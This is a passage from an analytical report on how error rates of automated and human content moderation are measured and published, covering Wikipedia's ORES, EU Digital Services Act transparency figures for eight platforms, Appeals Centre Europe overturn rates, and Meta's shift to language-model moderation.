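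### What has replaced the 2019 system

Wikimedia has moved ORES's models to newer infrastructure called Lift Wing and offers models named Revert Risk as replacements, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Help migrate WikiLoop*. The older models still run there. The move caused at least one failure. In 2023, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *fiwiki RC filters classify all edits as 'very likely bad faith'* records, the Finnish edition's filters began to put that label on practically every edit. Reviewers could then no longer use the label to tell bad edits from good ones, and it would be useful to know how long they went on responding to it.

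*Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a newer model and compares it with ORES on edits from one week in July 2022. The new model covers 47 languages, while ORES covered 28. When each system was set to catch 75% of the edits that reviewers later reverted, 28% of the new model's flags were correct, compared with 22% for ORES. Reviewers reverted unregistered editors' edits 7.9 times as often as registered editors' edits. ORES predicted reverts 20 times as often for unregistered editors as for registered ones, and the new model predicted them 9.5 times as often.

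A version of the new model without information about the editor lowered this ratio to 3.1, but its precision fell to 20%. Which version is fairer depends on whether the reviewers' decisions that produced the 7.9 ratio were fair. If reviewers were too suspicious of unregistered editors, a model that matches their decisions has the same bias. Many reviewers could also see ORES's flags. The new model learned from six months of reverts made while those flags were in use, so it may have learned some of ORES's errors as if they were human judgements.

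The filters reviewers now see may not have the multilingual model's advantages. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add revertrisk-language-agnostic to RecentChanges filters* describes a simpler model that works without reading the language and has one threshold, at 0.95, instead of three levels. According to another Phabricator entry, this model is known to be biased against editors who appear as IP addresses. Some editions now give these editors a temporary username, which may change how software and reviewers treat them. The rollout has been partial, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request*, a proposal to add the new filters to nearly all Wikimedia sites, was still open in the 2025–26 planning year.

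Some editions also use Automoderator, which reverts edits without waiting for a person. Its developers estimated on Wikimedia Phabricator that about 1% of its reverts would be wrong at the threshold under discussion. They proposed to check this estimate by counting the reverts that other users undo, but that count would have the same weakness as the figure above.

### The same method on Facebook

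No later field study seems to have measured the effect of flags on reviewers' decisions as directly. The closest in method, *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), is about automatic removal and covers 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. Cheng worked at Meta, which owns Facebook. A classifier scored comments for violence and incitement, and Facebook hid those above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one.

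Facebook could still delete a comment below the threshold after a user reported it, and other systems could keep one above it from being deleted. The researchers therefore used fuzzy regression discontinuity, which divides the change in later behaviour at the threshold by the change in the chance of deletion. If crossing the threshold makes deletion 50 percentage points more likely and lowers later violations by 0.06 per user, deletion prevents 0.12 violations per user.

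In the week after Facebook deleted a comment by a first-time offender, the platform hid or deleted 0.12 fewer of that person's other comments, compared with an average of 0.23 for people just below the threshold. They also posted 4.6 fewer comments, compared with an average of 13. After four weeks, the effect on how much they posted was no longer detectable, but they still broke the rules less. In threads with up to 20 earlier comments, deletion also reduced later violations by other people. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on anyone.

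This is good evidence that deletion deters, but it doesn't show that Facebook deleted the right comments. "Violation" here means a comment that Facebook's systems acted on, so someone who learned to avoid words that trigger the classifier would appear to have stopped breaking the rules. The comparison also leaves out reviewers. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite a 2022 Wikipedia study by Wang and Zhu, which found that the effects of flagging differ between language editions, so the English estimates may not apply to other editions.

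### Ten comments and three kinds of judge

Wikipedia's records can't show whether reviewers, software and ordinary users would agree about the same item. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, compared all three on ten real comments from the news site AOL, whose comment sections run on OpenWeb's software. Two comments came from each of five categories: violence, hate speech, sexual content, personal attacks and doxxing (publishing someone's private details).

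For every comment, Barnoy had the original decision by OpenWeb's software and the final decision by one paid moderator. The software either published a comment and sent it to a moderator for checking, or held it until a moderator approved it. OpenWeb then surveyed 863 registered users, who saw only the text and chose whether to leave each comment up. They made 8,588 decisions and chose to leave the comment up 66% of the time.

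| | Comments published | Agreement with users | Agreement expected by chance | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 70% | 64.7% | 56.4% | 0.19 |
| Paid moderators | 50% | 54.3% | 50.0% | 0.09 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side publishes, kappa is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect, so both values are low. Users agreed with the software about 10 percentage points more often than with the moderators, but more than half of that difference arises because users and the software both published most comments.

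Barnoy reports a narrow margin of error for the 10-point difference, from 9.2 to 11.4. That margin accounts for the number of users but not for how the result might change with other comments. One of the ten comments was a doxxing comment that a moderator blocked but 78% of users would have published. If the moderator had approved it, the difference would have shrunk by about half. The software's choice was also not quite a final decision, since "publish" meant that a person would still check the comment.

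The software and the moderators agreed on six of the ten comments, one more than expected by chance. They disagreed on both hate speech comments, in opposite directions. The decisions may also not be independent, because a comment awaiting approval looks different from a live one, so the moderators may have known what the software had done.

Users' reasons suggest that much of the disagreement was about how bad a comment must be before it is removed. In 35% of their decisions to publish, users agreed that the comment was toxic but didn't think it was bad enough to remove. In another 38%, they said it wasn't toxic. Paid moderators have reason to be stricter because they must apply a publisher's policy and answer for the result. They may also have seen the surrounding conversation.

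A majority of users would have kept all five comments that the moderators blocked. The only comment that a majority would have removed was a sexual one that both the software and a moderator had let through. Whether the moderators wrongly removed five comments or the users missed five violations therefore depends on which group's judgement is the reference.

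## The error rates that platforms publish

The AOL study left open whether the moderators or the users had made the mistakes. A platform that publishes an error rate has to settle that question, normally by having people judge a sample of posts again. It treats their verdicts as the reference judgements and counts how often the original decisions differ from them. The choice of posts and the choice of judges can each change the error rate by several percentage points, and sometimes by far more.

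### Drawing the sample

The easiest posts to sample are the ones the platform has removed. Reviewers can use them to estimate precision, the share of removals that were correct, but not recall, because the sample excludes violations that stayed up. Accuracy in such a sample is the same as precision, because the platform removed every post in it.

To estimate recall, someone has to search the posts that the software did not flag. In the queue of 10,000 posts from the first section, the tool missed 20 violations among 9,330 unflagged posts. Suppose the platform has people read 400 of those. There is a 42% chance that they find no violations, which would put the estimated recall at 100%. If they find one, it represents about 23 violations among all the unflagged posts, and the estimate is 89%, close to the true 90%. If they find two, the estimate drops to 79%.

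A platform can reduce the number of posts it has to read by sampling more heavily from those that scored just below the threshold, then giving each of them less weight in the estimate. But the sample will still rarely include violations that scored near zero, such as an insult that was missing from the training data.

Precision takes much less work. If labellers find that 360 of 400 removed posts broke the rules, the estimate is 90%. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* posts, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

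margin = 1.96 · √(*p* · (1 − *p*) / *n*)

A precision of 90% measured on a sample of 400 posts has a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, so the true precision probably lies between 87% and 93%. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 3,500 posts. A platform that sampled 400 posts in each of the EU's 24 official languages would need 9,600 judgements, and it still couldn't reliably distinguish 90% precision in one language from 92% in another.

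### Choosing the judges

The margin of error accounts only for chance in which posts were sampled. It assumes that the labellers are right, but labellers often disagree. Two people could each find 360 violations in the same 400 removed posts and still disagree about which posts were violations.

| | Second labeller: violation | Second labeller: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller: violation | 330 | 30 |
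| First labeller: acceptable | 30 | 10 |

Suppose two labellers review the same 400 removed posts, each marks 90% of them as violations, and they agree on 340, or 85%. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance that Barnoy used, is therefore only (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.17. If each labeller had marked half of the posts as violations, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% would give a kappa of 0.70. Most removed posts do break the rules, so raw agreement on a sample of them overstates how consistent the labellers are.

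Either labeller alone would put precision at 90%. If a third person settles the 60 disputed posts, precision could be anywhere from 82.5% to 97.5%, a much wider range than the margin of error. Even with a high kappa, the labellers could be wrong, since people with the same training can make the same mistakes.

Platforms also publish prevalence, an estimate of the share of viewed content that breaks the rules. Labelling mistakes distort this estimate most when violations are rare. If the true prevalence is one in a thousand, and labellers wrongly mark one harmless item in a thousand, the measured prevalence doubles. Something like this seems to have happened at Meta. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes higher prevalence of nudity, graphic violence and bullying largely to changes in reviewers' training and workflows, which altered how they labelled the samples.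 Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the same reason for the next quarter's rise in measured nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, so the actual amount of nudity may not have changed.

Knowing that the platform has already removed a post may also sway the people labelling it. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, workers agreed far more with a model's labels after seeing them. Mixing removed posts with others that stayed up, without telling labellers which are which, would make the check more independent.

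### What EU law asks for

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, must report every six months and break these indicators down by official EU language.

Until 2025, platforms chose their own indicators. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the first half of that year, uses different ones for different services. For user reviews on Google Play, it gives a model's precision at launch as "at least 90%". For YouTube, it gives the share of views that went to videos breaking the rules, excluding spam. Reviewers judged a sample of views and put this share at 0.10–0.12% in the first quarter and 0.14–0.15% in the second. This share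 is a poor measure of the software because it would fall if moderators found more violations by hand, and it doesn't count wrongful removals.

TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives a single "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the same period, up from 99.12% in the previous half-year. The announcement doesn't define the term.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) replaced this variety with a common template. The largest platforms first used it for July to December 2025, with reports due by the end of February 2026. These platforms must report accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier, with a breakdown by language. A German video with English subtitles counts under the language that contains the violation, under both languages if the speech and subtitles break the rules equally, and under neither if only the images do.

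The instructions call for all three figures "for automatically removed content". Recall can't be calculated from removed content alone, because that excludes the violations that software missed. A platform has to include other posts, and the instructions for these fields don't specify which. They do require platforms to explain their indicators in a notes column and to describe their methods. Platforms should also describe, where possible, how error rates vary between groups, such as demographic groups. This is the closest the instructions come to addressing bias, but "where possible" gives platforms wide discretion. Information about the accuracy of human reviewers is optional.

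### Eight platforms in one table

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first reports in the new format from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. The accuracy, precision and recall below are the platforms' own figures. The last column gives the share of sampled items that must have broken the rules if all three figures describe the same sample. That calculation is not in the paper.

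| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | About 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible (145%) |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
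| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 59% |

The calculation works as follows. Let *A* be accuracy, *P* precision, *R* recall and *v* the share of items that break the rules. The software misses (1 − *R*) · *v* of all items and correctly catches *R* · *v*. For every correct catch there are (1 − *P*) / *P* wrong ones. Adding the misses to the wrong catches gives the total error, 1 − *A*, so:

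*v* = (1 − *A*) / [(1 − *R*) + *R* · (1 − *P*) / *P*]

Several platforms appear to have rounded their figures to whole percentages, which matters when the errors are few. LinkedIn's share could be anywhere from 3% to 11%, and Pinterest's from 63% to 86%. But rounding can't explain the gap between 1% and 96%, so the platforms almost certainly measured different things under the same headings.

Facebook's figures are what one would expect from a sample of all posts. If 100,000 posts include 500 violations, software with a recall of 52% and a precision of 96% catches 260 violations, misses 240 and wrongly removes about 11 acceptable posts. Those roughly 251 errors give an accuracy of 99.7%, so a platform can miss nearly half of all violations and truthfully report 100% accuracy, rounded to the nearest percent.

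YouTube's figures for user content are more extreme. Out of a million items, about 10,800 would break the rules. The software would catch 16 of them and wrongly act on two or three others. Its accuracy would be 98.9%, the same as if it did nothing.

The recall figure of 0.15% probably understates how well YouTube's software detects violations. According to Google, automated systems are the first to detect the vast majority of the content that YouTube reviews and acts on, and moderators may then confirm the decision. There are two possible explanations for the low figure, though both are guesses. It may count only what the software removed without a person, in which case a violation that the software flagged and a moderator removed would count as a miss. Or the sample may have come from videos that were still available, after the software had already removed most of what it could recognise.

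### Where TikTok's 93.8% probably comes from

At the other end of the table, TikTok's figures imply that about 964 of every 1,000 items in its sample broke the rules. The software would have caught 904 of those, missed 60, and wrongly removed about 22 of the 36 acceptable items. The sample can't represent ordinary posts, because TikTok removed about 0.4% of the videos published worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*.

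The recall figure is identical to the share of violating content that, according to Social Media Today, TikTok's automated systems handled without human review in the same period. The most likely explanation is that TikTok divided the violations its software handled alone by all the violations the company acted on. If so, the calculation leaves out violations that nobody found.

If so, this "recall" measures how much of the work TikTok has automated. It would rise if TikTok sent fewer cases to moderators, even if the software detected nothing new. Readers can check this in the report for the first half of 2026, when TikTok's automated share was 94.1%. If the recall in that report is also 94.1%, the match is very unlikely to be chance.

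The drop in TikTok's accuracy, from 99.2% under its own definition to 91.8% under the template, is also probably due to a change in counting. TikTok's reported removals rose at the same time, from about 27.8 million in the first half of 2025 to about 112 million in the second, and it seems unlikely that violations in the EU quadrupled within months.

Even so, if 97.6% of automated decisions were right and software made 93.8% of the 112 million removals in six months, about 2.5 million automated removals were wrong.

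### Why Snapchat's figures don't fit together

Snapchat reported a recall of 95%, a precision of 94% and an accuracy of 84%, but no single sample could produce all three figures. A recall of 95% means the software missed 5% of violations, so those misses make up at most 5% of the whole sample. A precision of 94% means that 6% of what it flagged was acceptable, so those wrong flags make up at most 6% of the whole sample. The total error is therefore at most 11%, and accuracy must be at least 89%.

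The same limit applies to an average over several classifiers or countries, as long as all three averages use the same weights. Snapchat must therefore have used different samples or different weights for different figures, or made a mistake. Using different samples can be reasonable, since removed posts are the natural sample for measuring precision and a wider sample is the natural one for recall. But then the three figures shouldn't be presented together as a description of one system. If a platform used separate samples, its implied share of violations in the last column of the table is also meaningless, even if it looks plausible.

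Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced the original report on 1 April 2026. The regulation allows new versions that correct errors or reflect a change of method, so these figures may have changed.

Facebook's recall of 52% is hard to compare with TikTok's 93.8%, because Facebook's denominator seems to include violations that stayed up, while TikTok's probably doesn't. Facebook's figure may well be more informative, even though it is lower.

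### Accuracy by language, or by country

Moderation software often performs worse in languages with little training data, which is a good reason to require separate figures for each language. Compliance with this requirement was poor. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram reported figures for all 24 languages.

| Platform | Breakdown of accuracy figures |
|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram | All 24 languages |
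| LinkedIn | 22 languages |
| X | 7 languages |
| Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube | By country |
| Pinterest | None |

(Elsewhere in the paper, LinkedIn appears among the platforms that reported by country, so its entry is less certain.)

Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content, and can't for some types of content, so it used countries instead. Pinterest consists mostly of images, which may be why it gave no breakdown. These are reasonable points about images, but a country is a poor substitute for a language when its speakers are a minority there. Suppose software catches 90% of violations in English and 30% in Irish, and one in fifty violations in Ireland is in Irish. Ireland's overall recall would be 88.8%, which would hide the low recall in Irish.

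Even a platform that tracks languages needs people who can read them to supply the reference judgements. Google counted three YouTube moderators who had reviewed at least ten videos in Irish during the first half of 2025, and none for Maltese. It says moderators may use translation tools in some cases. If labellers judge Maltese posts in machine translation and the translation softens a threat, the post will look acceptable and the software will appear to have been right to leave it alone.

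### Which decisions count as automated

Error rates for automated moderation also depend on what a platform calls automated. Under the Digital Services Act's second reporting system, platforms must submit a statement of reasons to a public database for each decision that restricts content. The template and the database now use matching categories, and the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents this as a way to check one against the other.

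Trujillo and colleagues compared 630 million statements in the database with the platforms' own reports, and the two often disagree. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but didn't mark any database entry as fully automated. X marked nearly all its entries as not automated, although it supposedly made the decisions on the day people posted the content. Pinterest's entries mostly describe detection by people followed by a partly automated decision, while its report describes very high levels of full automation.

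Some totals in the platforms' reports also differ widely from those in the database. YouTube reported 29.95 million actions that it took on its own initiative against user content for breaking its terms, but its database entries show only 0.17 million. Snapchat reported 19.79 million, and its entries show 0.69 million. For several platforms, an outsider who wanted an independent sample of automated decisions would not know which database entries to draw from. The entries also don't identify the posts, so a researcher couldn't judge the posts again.

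The accuracy of automation may also be a poor guide to how a platform handles a particular kind of violation. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Snapchat's hate speech moderation report* notes that proactive automated tools made only about 0.87% of Snapchat's hate speech enforcement decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025. The 94% precision of Snapchat's software is therefore of almost no use to someone whose post Snapchat removed as hate speech.

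Most of the large platforms have since published reports on the first half of 2026, and the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists them. Social Media Today's summary of TikTok's report gives about 104 million removals and 3,738 moderators for the EU, but no accuracy figures. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of all eight platforms' error rates for that period yet, so it isn't known whether their definitions have become more similar.

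### Meta's precision measure

Meta also publishes a worldwide precision figure outside the EU's template and explains its method in *Precision* (2025). Meta samples content in several languages that it has acted against on Facebook and Instagram, and people label each item as violating or not. Two people may judge the same item, with a third to break ties. Precision is the estimated number of items that broke the rules divided by the estimated number Meta acted on. The figure covers most enforcement actions.

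The explanation gives no sample size and doesn't say how often two people judge an item, how often they disagree, or whether they know what Meta did with it. It does promise a 95% range around each estimate, though the headline results come without one. (It also has an unfortunate slip: its example of 98–99% precision describes 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 items as "incorrectly identified", where it must mean correctly.)

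| Period | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | More than 90% | More than 87% |
| End of the first half of 2026 | About 91% | About 92% |

The later figures come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Instagram's improvement looks real unless the samples were small. Facebook may not have improved at all, since its earlier figure of "more than 90%" may already have been 91%.

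When Meta introduced the measure, it said that about one removal in ten was a mistake and that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Both figures describe the same mistakes, since Meta removes less than 1% of what people post and a tenth of 1% is 0.1%. The second figure sounds reassuring because it is a share of all posts, including those Meta had no reason to remove. For every 100 billion posts, 0.1% would be 100 million wrong removals.

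A quarterly average can also obscure a short rise in errors. Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" in the fourth quarter of 2025. If Meta normally makes ten wrong removals for every 90 right ones, doubling the wrong ones lowers precision from 90% to about 82% while the bug lasts. If the bug lasted two days, precision for the quarter would fall only to 89.8%, a change well within the margin of error for most samples.

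Meta's EU reports give a higher precision, 96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram. The two sets of figures are compatible because they cover different decisions. The EU template covers automated removals in the EU, while Meta's own measure is worldwide and combines decisions by software and reviewers. The labelling methods may also differ.

The two figures don't show whether Facebook's reviewers are worse than its software. If software made half of the removals with a precision of 96%, and the overall figure is 90%, the reviewers' half must have had a precision of 84%. But that calculation assumes the software is as precise outside the EU as inside it, and there's no evidence for that. The comparison would also be unfair, because software removes the clear cases and leaves the doubtful ones to people, who could make more mistakes on those even if they were more accurate than the software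 on every kind of post.

Precision is also a weak target because a platform can raise it by removing only the most obvious violations and missing more of the rest, as in the example of conditional delegation. Meta describes its approach in 2025 as allowing more speech and using automated systems in a more targeted way, which could raise precision in this way. Prevalence is the natural check, and Meta reports that it stayed much the same in most areas.

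That check may be getting less independent. In March 2026, Meta said that its next reports would include prevalence figures measured with the help of AI tools. The next report shows nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement, which may be right. But if similar models help both to remove nudity and to label the sample, images that both miss aren't counted, and prevalence appears to fall. Having people label part of the sample without seeing the AI's answer would show how much of the fall is real.

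### The missing figures for reviewers

None of these numbers gives the error rate of human reviewers, or of a reviewer and a tool together. The EU's figures concern automation, and a platform may leave its reviewers out. Meta's precision figure combines reviewers' decisions with the software's and, like any measure of precision, doesn't count violations that stayed up. People had a part in about 5.9% of TikTok's removals in the first half of 2026, roughly 6 million, and the template doesn't require an error rate for any of them.

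The software's own figures can't fill this gap. In the earlier example, recall fell from 90% to 63% once a reviewer had checked the tool's flags, so a platform that reported only the tool's recall would give a badly wrong picture of what its users see, even though the figure was accurate for the tool.

Platforms already hold most of the data they would need to measure how well moderators decide with a tool's help. Whenever a moderator reviews a post with the tool's verdict showing, the platform can record both the verdict and the moderator's decision. It then needs reference judgements on a sample of those posts from people who have seen neither. This would give *c*, how often moderators decide correctly when the tool is right, and *r*, how often they do when it is wrong. Hiding the verdict for a random share of posts would show whether moderators decide better with it or without it.

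Estimating *r* to within five percentage points takes about 400 posts on which the tool was wrong, so the number of posts labellers must judge depends on how often the tool's flags are wrong. The flags of the tool in the example are right 27% of the time, so labellers would find 400 wrong flags among about 550 flagged posts. If 97.6% of a tool's flags were right, they would have to judge nearly 17,000.

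## Appeals, oversight rules and reports from inside

EU rules, US rules and an international standard for translation companies all require a person to take part in some of these decisions. They differ in whom they bind and when the person must be involved, and all are vague about how closely that person must review the material.

### What the rules ask of the person

The Digital Services Act allows platforms to remove posts automatically and requires human involvement only when a user complains. Article 20(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and not by automated means alone. The word "supervision" is imprecise. The rule is clearly met when a moderator reads and decides a complaint, but it is less clear whether it is met when a manager approves 500 automated rejections in one batch.

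The EU's AI Act is the only one of these texts that mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, override or stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

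These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), set fixed delays for the high-risk rules. The original date was 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as migration and employment, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

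Even then, Article 14 won't cover most moderation and translation. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary content moderation. It includes tools that help officials examine asylum claims, but the Act exempts many systems that only do preparatory work for such decisions, and its preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example. Article 14 could therefore cover software that assesses whether a claimant's evidence is reliable, but not the software that translated it.

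In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act that covers machine translation in health programmes receiving federal money from the department. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Hospital discharge instructions plainly qualify. The physicians in the earlier experiment who judged Chinese translations from quality labels or back-translations could not have satisfied this rule, however well they did, because they couldn't read Chinese.

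ISO 18587, the 2017 post-editing standard, binds a translation company only if the company seeks certification or a client writes the standard into a contract. It covers full post-editing, which should produce a text comparable to a human translation done from scratch. The post-editor needs a translator's qualifications, such as a degree in translation or five years of full-time experience. The standard sets no minimum time per page and no share of errors that the post-editor must catch.

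### Disputes that reach an outside body

Appeals are one of the few processes in which someone outside a platform reviews its decisions. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body, certified under the Digital Services Act, that settles disputes between users and six platforms. Its staff judge whether a platform followed its own policies. Users pay nothing, and platforms don't have to comply with the decisions.

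Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, and about 12,400 were within its remit and complete enough to process. By the end of March it had decided 10,285 of them, taking 65 days on average. Its staff had seen the content in only 2,907 of these cases, and they overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of those, or 59%.

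In the other 7,378 cases, the platform didn't supply the content and the centre ruled for the user by default. The table divides the decisions by type. The last column is approximate because the report rounds the totals for some types, and the figure for accounts is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

| What the user disputed | Decided after seeing the content | Overturned | Decided by default |
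|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed the user's content | about 590 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| Platform left up content the user objected to | about 2,160 | 63% | about 1,100 |
| Platform suspended the user's account | under 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |

Content that is still online is easier to judge, because the centre can follow the user's link if the platform sends nothing. For removed posts and suspended accounts, the centre depends on the platform to send the material.

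The rates also differ between platforms. Each cell in the next table gives the overturn rate and the number of cases the centre reviewed. The last column covers only the "left up" cases that users had reported as hate speech.

| Platform | Content removed | Content left up | Left up after a hate speech report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 55% of 341 | 55% of 599 | 61% of 385 |
| Instagram | 47% of 167 | 71% of 770 | 74% of 565 |
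| TikTok | 49% of 83 | 63% of 564 | 83% of 291 |
| YouTube | – | 53% of 227 | 58% of 192 |

TikTok has the highest overturn rate for hate speech, but Instagram has the highest for all content left up. Outside hate speech, the centre overturned 41% of TikTok's decisions to leave content up and 63% of Instagram's. A ranking of platforms therefore depends heavily on which kinds of case people send.

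The direction of errors within a single policy may be more informative. On restricted goods and services, the centre overturned 65 of 100 removals and none of 19 decisions to leave content up, which suggests platforms are too strict there. On hate speech, it overturned 45% of removals and 70% of decisions to leave content up, so in the disputes it saw, platforms were more often too lenient.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

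The centre concludes that users shouldn't assume a platform has got it right. That is fair advice for someone with a grievance, but the 59% is almost no guide to how often platforms are wrong overall, because people mostly contest decisions they think are mistaken, both here and in platforms' internal appeals.

Suppose two platforms each remove 100,000 posts. The first removes 5,000 by mistake and the second 10,000. On both platforms, 20% of people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal. People whose posts broke the rules appeal less often, 1% of them on the first platform and 5% on the second, perhaps because the second has an easier appeal form. Assume both platforms decide every appeal correctly.

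| | Wrong removals | Appeals against wrong removals | Appeals against right removals | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First platform | 5% | 1,000 | 950 | 51% |
| Second platform | 10% | 2,000 | 4,500 | 31% |

The second platform makes twice as many mistakes but has a much lower overturn rate. It would look worse by that measure if it made its appeals form harder to find.

The centre's caseload shows that the choice of cases affects the overturn rate. Nearly half of the content it reviewed had been reported as hate speech and left up by platforms. Three organisations that campaign on hate speech, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases about content left up and won 68% of them. These organisations look for posts that break the rules and submit the ones they find. This work is useful, but it produces a set of cases that is far from a random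 sample. Without their cases, the overturn rate for content left up would drop from 63% to roughly 58%.

Missing evidence distorts the figures further. If the centre counted default decisions as overturned, its overall overturn rate would be 88% instead of 59%. Its staff never saw the content in those cases, so nobody knows what they would have concluded. For removed posts, the share of mistaken decisions among the cases decided could be from about 17%, if the platforms were right about everything they withheld, to 84%, if they were wrong about all of it. For suspended accounts, the range is about 1% to 98%, so the 35% in the table is close to meaningless as a description of the whole group.

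Platforms may have withheld content for reasons unrelated to whether their moderation decisions were correct. Appeals Centre Europe reports that platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content, sent only the text of the user's profile, or argued that the dispute fell outside the law. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts.

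The overturn rate measures disagreement between the centre and the platforms, so it shows platform error only if the centre's judgement is correct. Platforms rejected or didn't answer most of the decisions in the three organisations' cases, and the centre knows of only a handful that they carried out. The centre may well be right, but a platform that interprets its own hate speech policy differently will not see those cases as errors.

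### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

The biggest recent change to people's role in moderation is at Meta, which announced in March 2026 that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on the outside firms that employ many of its moderators. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the new tools as built on large language models. Meta (2026) said the systems would take on repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas where offenders keep changing tactics, such as drug sales and scams. People would still make the most complex and consequential decisions, such as those about reports to the police.

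Meta also said it would move to "AI-first enforcement" only when the technology had consistently beaten its existing systems in all its tests, and that it would compare the models' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers.

*Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that, by June, language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review at Meta. The newspaper also reported that Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten requests for some types of content by the end of the year. Sources told the newspaper that the savings, worth billions of dollars, would help pay for Meta's investment in AI. Meta disputes this and says its reason is quality.

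Its evidence comes from internal tests, in which the models on average made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers when enforcing the rules and found 10% more real violations.

Some Meta employees, however, told the Financial Times that the rollout of AI moderation was too fast. One said that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. heise online also reports a complaint, which Meta rejects, that the company lacked adequate measures of the models' performance.

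In November, The Guardian published further accounts from anonymous employees. They described "skeleton teams" and models that misread nuance, especially outside English, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). One tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Staff also said that users, even those who knew someone at the company, now found it harder to reach anyone who could correct a mistake. Summaries of the article disagree about the size of the cuts. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams had two-thirds or half of their former staff, while Infobae (2026) says they had a half or a third.

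### What 13% fewer mistakes would mean

Both sides could be right. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 correctly and 100 by mistake. That 90% precision is close to the figure of about 91% that Meta publishes for Facebook. If "mistakes" means wrong removals, the models would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 by mistake. Precision would rise to 92%, but about one removal in twelve would still be wrong, so employees would keep seeing harmless posts disappear.

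The total number of mistakes could grow. If the models were cheap enough that Meta reviewed twice as many posts, they would make 174 wrong removals for every 100 that people had made. Employees made a similar point to The Guardian, saying that each fault reaches more users because AI works so much faster than a person.

An average can also hide a loss for some groups. Suppose 90 of the reviewers' 100 mistakes were in major languages and 10 in smaller ones. If the models cut the 90 to 72 but raised the 10 to 15, the total would be 87. That is exactly 13% fewer mistakes overall, but 50% more in the smaller languages. Meta says its models cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, but coverage doesn't guarantee accuracy, and the company hasn't published the result by language.

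The examples Meta chose in March also look flattering next to the average. Meta said then that one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If the models catch 10% more violations and make 13% fewer mistakes on average across policies, the gains on other policies must be much smaller, and on some the models may do worse than people. Meta released the averages later, so the tests may not be comparable.

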